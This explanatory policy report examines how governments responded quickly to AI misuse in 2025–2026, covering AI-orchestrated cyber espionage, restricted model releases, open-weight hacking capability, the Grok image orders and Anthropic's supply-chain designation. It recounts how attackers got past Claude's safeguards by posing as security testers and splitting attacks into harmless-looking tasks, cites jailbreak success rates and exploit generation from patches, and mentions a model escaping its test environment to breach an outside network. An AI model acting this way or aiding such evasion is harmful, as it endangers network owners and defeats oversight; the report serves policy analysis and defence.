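# Government instruments for responding quickly to malicious uses of advanced AI models

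## Malicious use of AI models and the instruments governments have

Malicious use of an AI model, or misuse, means deliberately using the model to do harm. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money is misusing a model, and so is an intelligence service that uses one to break into a ministry's network. Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because these can now do work that once required rare specialists. Policy instruments are the guidance, agreements, purchasing rules, orders and statutes that a government uses to change what developers, users and potential victims do. Some take effect within days and others only after years. In 2026 several governments used the fast ones, which raises the question of how much care, fairness and durability a government gives up when it moves quickly.

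Intent separates misuse from the other ways AI can hurt people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are unintended failures, such as wrong medical advice or a model that escapes its operators' control. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide adoption. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model escaped its test environment on its own and broke into an outside organisation's network. The intrusion was serious, but it was not malicious use because no person had set out to attack that organisation. The distinction matters for policy because a government can deter, identify or prosecute someone with bad intentions, while a malfunction calls mainly for better engineering and testing.

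*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of misuse as strong for cyberattacks and fraud, which have many recorded incidents, but as resting mainly on capability tests and expert judgement for catastrophic risks. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, yet some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and hands-on procedures would still stop most novices from making biological weapons. A government that acts against biological misuse is therefore acting on test scores rather than recorded attacks.

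### Two events that made speed a concern

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The company reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group was targeting roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation and gave them to several instances of Claude.

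People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source hacking software, so a less well-funded group could plausibly build something similar.

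Anthropic mapped the operation over ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The model's errors also hindered its operators. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Malfunction and misuse can therefore overlap. Nearly everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, also lists the campaign and attributes it a little more cautiously, as "likely China nexus". Governments had an uncomfortably small role, since a private company found the operation and cut it off within days.

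The other event was Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

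Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. AISI is a government body that has measured this ability in frontier models since 2023. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, records that some observers took the restricted release for a publicity stunt, but AISI's independent tests suggest otherwise.

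Glasswing gave trusted defenders a limited head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that these defenders found. They also report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, has strong abilities of the same kind. Z.ai released it in August, about four months after the Mythos announcement, which is less time than many ordinary regulatory procedures take.

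### Where a government can act

An attack that uses an AI model requires a developer that built the model, an attacker, a way for the attacker to access the model, and a vulnerable system. A government can act on any of these four.

A government can ask or require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, build in refusals and filters, and protect the models' weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up each model. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo to the US government, Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable thieves. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the controls that the company places on its customers. Rosen and Covino also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to negotiate access to models that companies use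 only internally, since these are often stronger than the public ones.

Access controls determine who may use a model and with which safeguards. Glasswing was a private access control, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a three-tier programme that checks the credentials of security professionals. Governments can also restrict access, for instance through export controls. RUSI distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders. It criticises the lack of shared standards because an organisation that is denied access may not know the criteria or have any way to contest them.

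Acting on the user means finding the person behind the requests. Companies ban accounts, police and prosecutors pursue criminals, and intelligence agencies track hostile states, whose hackers can rarely be brought before a foreign court. Each company sees only its own customers, so an attacker can spread the work across several companies to avoid notice. Rosen and Covino therefore propose an exchange for model and cloud providers to share what they know about hostile agents.

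Governments can also protect the systems under attack, whichever model the attacker used and wherever it came from. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for the US government to rank vulnerabilities by urgency, set a security baseline for the software it buys, and pay for repairs that local utilities, open-source projects and others cannot afford.

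Publishing a fix can also help attackers, though, because it shows them where the flaw is, often before users have received the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from fixes for the Firefox browser. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page. The method worked against six recent releases.

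Unlike patching, controls on developers and access also hinder defenders. Finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so a model that refuses all requests to find flaws cannot help the people defending a hospital or a bank.

### What open-weight models change

A developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. According to AISI, once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards in copies already downloaded, or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

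In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. Still, the exact rate matters less than it would for a closed model, because an attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

A restriction on a closed model works only until an open-weight model catches up. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure using a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a wider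 range, three to twelve months, for AI capabilities in general.

AISI's newest result, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fits the pattern. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three simulated corporate networks it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. It refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that a successful attack cost about $42. Simulated networks are generally easier to attack than well-defended real ones, where staff watch for intruders, so these results are better evidence of how the models compare than of how many companies an attacker could breach.

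Open release of a model's weights removes most of a government's control over access and makes users much harder to find, since an attacker can run the model offline on private machines. The government can still pressure the developer before release, if the developer is within its jurisdiction, and strengthen the defences of potential targets. Blocking open release altogether would sacrifice benefits, because organisations can run open models without sending data to anyone and some safety research depends on having the weights.

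### The instruments, from guidance to statute

The table is ordered from weakest to strongest legal force. The upper rows are soft law, meaning guidance, pledges and standards that set expectations but that courts cannot enforce.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and technical standards | Almost any public agency | No one |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, usually at a government's invitation | No one in court; a company that breaks it risks its reputation |
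| Access agreement, which lets a government body test a model | A testing body such as CAISI, together with a developer | The developer that signs, on the terms it negotiated |
| Purchasing rule | A government, as a customer | Companies that want its contracts |
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; companies only indirectly, unless a statute gives the president power over them |
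| Binding operational directive | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Federal civilian agencies |
| Order to a named company, such as an "is-informed" letter that it needs an export licence | A ministry or regulator that already has the power under a statute | That company |
| Regulation | An agency to which the legislature has delegated power | Everyone in the class it covers |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone it covers, until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |

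This order is approximate. A directive to federal agencies is compulsory for them but does not bind private companies. A formally optional purchasing rule can be nearly compulsory for a company that depends on government contracts, and guidance becomes more binding when a purchasing rule incorporates it.

A government's request also carries more weight when it has a stronger instrument available. On 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government preview of certain models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory export-control order. RUSI concludes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". It contrasts the executive order, which relies on a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 give the AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models. Two governments can thus ask for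 much the same access but give a company very different means of knowing or disputing what it must provide.

### How to compare the cases

This report applies the same measures to every case, starting with the trigger, which is the event that prompted the government to act. Response time is the number of days from the trigger to the instrument's first practical effect, such as a model going offline or an agency installing a patch. A signing ceremony does not count. The choice of trigger can change the figure a great deal, so a fair comparison has to state which one it uses. The June export-control order restricting Fable 5 came three days after Anthropic launched that model, but 66 days after the company announced Mythos Preview.

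An instrument's legal basis is the statute, contract or other authority behind it, which determines the people and organisations it binds. Instruments also differ in who can reverse them. An official may be able to withdraw an order overnight, while the company subject to it may have no appeal except a lawsuit that lasts longer than the order. Some rules also have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless someone renews them. The last measure is whether there is evidence that the instrument made misuse rarer, harder or less damaging.

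### Why effect is hard to measure

The effect of a successful instrument is hard to measure because the attacks it prevents leave no record. If hackers breach fewer hospitals in the months after a government order, the order may have stopped them, the hospitals may have patched their systems for other reasons, or the hackers may have switched to banks. To distinguish between these explanations, an analyst needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the order. When a single country acts once while the technology is changing fast, there is almost nothing to compare the outcome with.

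Recorded attacks are also a poor guide. An increase could mean that AI is helping attackers or that defenders have become better at noticing attacks, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment. The same problem arose in October 2026, when a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures earned the month the nickname "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) interprets the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, and the same numbers are consistent with both interpretations.

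Account bans can also displace attacks instead of stopping them. An attacker who loses a Claude account can switch to another company's model or download an open one. Anthropic's records would then show a successful ban even though nothing had changed for the victim.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful measure, but waiting for better proof may leave people exposed. In practice, officials fall back on things they can count, such as accounts banned, flaws repaired, days until a patch, or the share of harmful requests that get past a safeguard. Those figures can show that a company or agency complied, but they are weaker evidence that people were protected. For example, Glasswing counted more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many of them an attacker would have found and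 used, or how many users had installed the repairs before GLM-5.3 arrived.

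## The January 2026 orders against Grok's image tool

The earliest of the 2026 cases involved pictures rather than hacking. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, which took only a picture and a few words. Some of the people in the photographs were children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. Within about a month, governments on three continents had used existing powers to act against one or both companies.

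The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", a category that includes a lot of legal swimwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to a news report on LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Only some of the three million images were illegal, and which ones depends on the country.

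xAI had made this misuse very easy. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them. That helps to explain why most governments went after the company before its users.

No single event marks the start, so the table counts days from 25 December, the first day of the AI Forensics sample. It also includes the company's own changes because their timing relative to the other events matters.

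| Date (2026) | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 8 | India gives X 72 hours to remove illegal images and report back |
| 3 January | 9 | Malaysia sends X and xAI a first notice |
| 5 January | 11 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, tells X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 January | 14 | xAI limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | 16 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
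| 11 January | 17 | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | 18 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | 20 | California opens an investigation; xAI restricts image editing for all users |
| 16 January | 22 | California demands that xAI stop |
| By 23 January | 29 | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | 32 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | 38 | Indonesia announces a conditional return |

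### What each government could do

India's information technology ministry relied on the Information Technology Act 2000 and rules from 2021, as the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported. It threatened to remove X's protection under Section 79 of the Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to MyIndMakers' *Government warns X over failure to curb obscene AI-generated content*. X asked for more time, then replied on 7 January that it was already "in compliance", according to LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law* (2026). Government sources told Storyboard18 that X later accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The worldwide estimate of three million images is more than 800 times the number of items blocked, though many of those images would not have broken Indian law.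 Removal also comes late for the person pictured, since other users may already have copied the image.

Malaysia's communications commission sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. It cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and offensive content online. X's two replies focused on letting users report bad images, according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026). The commission found this insufficient and restricted Grok nationwide. According to Bernama (2026), it lifted the restriction about twelve days later, after X confirmed that it had put safeguards in place, but the commission said it would keep monitoring the service.

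Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, a day before Malaysia. It acted under a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. When it imposed the block, the ministry also demanded an explanation from X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). On 26 January the minister was still waiting for proof of compliance, The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reported. X then wrote to say that it had strengthened its technical protections, restricted some features and activated procedures for handling incidents. The ministry said it would test these claims and block Grok again if they proved false, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

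Britain started quickly but then moved more slowly. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the worst of it, and remove it swiftly. Ofcom's announcement of 12 January 2026 lists possible penalties, including a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before imposing a fine, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a full chance to respond.

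The Act also fitted chatbots badly. Parliament wrote it mainly for services where users share things with each other, search engines and pornography sites. In an update of 3 February 2026, Ofcom explained that it could investigate images that Grok's account posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The law could therefore treat the same picture differently depending on where it appeared. Ofcom could still consider whether xAI needed age checks for pornographic material.

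Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no finding and imposed no fine on X over Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that users of some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. This is the clearest change that Ofcom attributes to its questions, but Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

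The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its investigation, described in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), examines, among other things, whether X submitted a risk assessment for Grok's functions before deploying them. The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to IT-Online, and in December it had fined X €120 million for unrelated breaches of the same law.

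More than ten months later the investigation still had no outcome. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of them. She wonders whether Europe needs new rules, such as the ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in December 2026, or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok case gives some support for enforcing existing rules, because the duty to assess risks was already in force. But a breach of a ban on a type of tool is simpler to establish than a breach of the Digital Services Act, which takes a long argument about the systems and paperwork a platform uses to manage its risks.

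California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Such a letter is a formal demand, and Bonta would have to go to court to compel the company to comply. The letter cited state decency laws and a two-week-old law on deepfake pornography, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). It gave xAI five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The letter cannot have caused xAI's restriction on image editing for all users, because xAI announced the restriction before Bonta sent the letter.

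### Whether blocking worked fastest

Once an official has decided on a block, it works far faster than any investigation. TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* (2026) notes that the Malaysian directive took effect on the day the commission issued it.

xAI first responded on 8 January, two days before Indonesia's block, when governments had only sent it letters. It put image generation behind a paywall, which was a poor fix because anyone willing to pay could carry on. It announced a more substantial change on 14 January, after two blocks and the opening of Ofcom's investigation, and on the day California opened its own. Any or all of these could have prompted the change, as could the bad publicity. The Philippines still announced a ban the next day, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

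How quickly a government can block a service depends mostly on who may order the block. In Indonesia a ministry can do it, and in Malaysia the communications commission can, but in the UK Ofcom has to persuade a court. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action". His letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), explains that even an interim order would in practice take about as much evidence as a full one. He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to act at once in urgent cases, with safeguards.

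Malaysia shows that a regulator can act quickly and still hear from the company first. Its commission sent X two notices and read two replies before imposing the block, all in eight days. However, nobody outside the commission had to agree that the block was justified.

### Getting round a block

A national block stops people who don't try to avoid it, but users can get past many such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. X's own fix had a similar weakness because it relied partly on geo-blocking, which refuses requests based on where the user appears to be.

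Users could also switch to another part of the same product. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) records that X's mid-January changes reportedly covered the public Grok account but not the Grok Assistant, another way of using the chatbot on X. People in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Reuters's finding is the strongest evidence against the January measures because it concerns the safeguards that were supposed to replace the blocks.

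Ofcom had already fined a separate AI nudification site for lacking proper age checks before it opened the case against X. The rules are hard to enforce against small sites like this. Griffiths describes mirror sites, which reproduce a blocked site at a new address, and services that withdraw from Britain but could easily return. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act, worth more than £7 million in total, and had collected £135,000. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and X is a far easier target than an anonymous site with no British assets. When someone runs an open-weight image model on their own computer, there is no service to block.

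Blocking can still help. Much of the harm occurred because the tool took so little effort to use. It was part of a social network, was free until 8 January, and published its results in front of an audience. Someone who has to install a VPN or find a disreputable website may not bother. The blocks also gave Indonesia and Malaysia bargaining leverage. Malaysia received two unsatisfactory replies before its block and a confirmation of safeguards afterwards. But X announced its worldwide change between the block and the confirmation, and India obtained removals and an admission without blocking anything, so the blocks may have added little to what X would have done anyway.

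Measuring the effect on misuse would require repeating the January counts under the new safeguards. Ofcom planned a similar exercise, an audit in February and March in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom's October update gives no figures for how often Grok still complied.

### The cost to lawful users

Grok also answers questions, writes text and explains posts, so blocking it denies these uses to people who never used it to undress anyone in images. Ofcom makes this objection itself in its February update, where it calls blocking a "significant regulatory intervention" that it is unlikely to make routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. It also says that the law sets a high bar for blocking.

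Malaysia's commission replied that its restriction was a "reasonable precautionary measure" while the legal process continued, and that it would end once effective safeguards were in place (Bernama, 2026). The country's communications minister told Parliament that the restriction was meant to protect vulnerable groups (The Vibes, *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*, 2026). An Indonesian official told reporters that manipulated photographs violate people's privacy and image rights and cause psychological, social and reputational harm (Michigan Public, 2026).

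These replies show that the harm was serious, but they do less to explain why a narrower measure would not have been enough. The best explanation is probably technical. An internet provider can block Grok, but it cannot easily tell encrypted image requests from encrypted text requests. Only xAI could switch off the image tool alone, and in early January it had not done so. If so, a short block is defensible as a way to make the company act, and Malaysia's lasted only about twelve days. The case for Indonesia's block was weaker by its third week, when xAI had already restricted image editing and the ministry was waiting for paperwork, although the later Reuters findings suggest that the ministry was right to distrust X's assurances.

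### Prosecuting the person who misuses the model

Criminal law avoids restricting lawful users because it punishes only offenders. X also preferred this approach, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to a report on LexisNexis. Britain already banned sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. From 6 February 2026 it also became an offence there to create such an image or ask for one. The new offence covers users of private chatbots, whom the Online Safety Act does not cover.

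The United States has gone furthest in tying prosecution to AI-assisted hacking. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the attorney general to prioritise three existing federal criminal laws: 18 U.S.C. 1028, which covers fraud with identity documents and other people's identifying information; 1030, which covers breaking into or damaging computers; and 1343, which covers fraud by electronic communication. A single attack can violate all three, for example if someone uses a model to get into a hospital's network, take patients' identities, and bill an insurer in their names.

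The priority applies to anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during such a break-in to further another crime. The order mentions people who use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to take data unlawfully for criminal use. It also covers "all other applicable Federal criminal laws", but only where there is illegal access to a computer. Someone who asked Grok to undress a classmate or a fraudster who phoned a victim using a cloned voice would therefore fall outside it. Other laws may well apply to both, but section 4 does not make enforcing them a priority.

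The section creates no offence and raises no penalty, since a president cannot do either by executive order. Prosecutors must still prove everything they had to prove before, which for most computer-crime charges includes that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. That could be difficult if an agent broke into a network that its user had never told it to attack. The order can change how the Justice Department spends its time, but section 4 sets no deadline and does not require the attorney general to report on results, whereas other parts of the order give agencies 30 or 60 days to act. A victim cannot sue to enforce the section.

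This makes its response time hard to define. The instruction applied from 2 June 2026, the day the president signed it, but its first practical effect would be a case that prosecutors would otherwise have brought later or not at all. A count of new AI-related charges would not show whether the instruction had this effect, since prosecutors could have filed the same charges under the same three laws in May.

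Prosecution has one advantage over controls on models. The main question under the computer-crime law is whether a person had permission to enter a system, and a court can examine contracts and hear witnesses to find out, though only after the break-in. Controls on a model usually have to rely on the user's claim, as in the Claude Code campaign of 2025.

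## Procurement rules and the supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Blocks and prosecutions rely on a government's power to make and enforce law, but a government can also act as a customer. It can decide what to buy, and on what terms, without new powers from the legislature, which makes procurement one of the quicker ways to put conditions on an AI developer. The government can add a contract clause, set an eligibility requirement or exclude a supplier.

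A contract clause starts as a term in an agency's request for bids. The developer accepts it or loses the sale. Many developers sell through a larger company, the prime contractor, which copies the term into its agreements with subcontractors. A developer's other customers notice the clause only if the developer changes its product for everyone. Anthropic made separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so the looser terms it gave those customers did not extend to the public.

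Eligibility requirements apply before there is a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude also passed the federal government's strictest security checks for cloud services holding unclassified data. Such requirements may also benefit other customers who use the same servers, but meeting them takes a long time.

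When the government excludes a supplier, an official names it, agencies remove its products, and contractors stop using them in government work. The contractors then demand the same of their own suppliers, so a developer can lose customers that have never sold anything to the government.

### The dispute over military and surveillance uses

In early 2026 the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, excluded Anthropic. The dispute was over what the department itself could do with Claude, not over misuse by criminals or hostile states. The case matters for misuse policy because it shows how fast and how far an exclusion can spread, and because an official might one day use the same power against a developer whose models criminals had exploited.

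US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system uses deadly force without human control. The department nevertheless awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

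On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" term to all of the department's contracts for AI services. The term loosened developers' controls on their models, which shows that a government can use its buying power to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, observed that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger and essential to national security.

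Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a post on Truth Social, to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving heavy users such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man cited a legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to contractors three days later in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*.

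### How far the exclusion spread

Agencies began to act before the paperwork was complete. On 27 February, one day after Amodei's public refusal, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of the models. The agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause work that involved them.

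The posts covered far more than weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in its 26 March opinion that the president's ban would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's post, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors to check their contracts for supply-chain clauses and to expect instructions from the department and from prime contractors. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and told them to add the ban to current and future contracts. Uses of Claude were difficult to find because a subcontractor might have built it into a product, or an engineer might have used it to write software that contained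 no trace of it. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on such cases.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, but the government did not rebut them.

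The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But he had not withdrawn the order by late August, and law firms had been advising clients to reconsider their ties with the company. An order without legal authority thus affected companies' decisions for four weeks, until a court blocked it.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March in two letters, each based on a different statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. It sued over both on 9 March and had to use two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the second statute.

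| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation stays in force |
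| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The March injunction also stopped other agencies from carrying out the president's ban. The department could still choose a different supplier by ordinary means. Contractors still had duties under the 2018 act, as the law firm A&O Shearman warned, so the victory in California changed little for many defence companies.

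In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The district court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

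The department had also skipped steps meant to ensure that even a fast designation is made carefully. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones the department considered. Hegseth mentioned none in his letters to Congress. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, provided the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. His four-page memorandum was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

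The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled during the litigation, MeriTalk reported. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed its designation on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision too.

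In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 act and the Constitution. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Neither word requires bad intentions, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act's list of verbs and its history as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

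The statutes' wording explains part of the disagreement between the courts. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which is hard to apply to a company that states its conditions openly, while "manipulate" can at least be read neutrally. The courts also differed on how far to trust the department. Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage even with maximum deference, whereas the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

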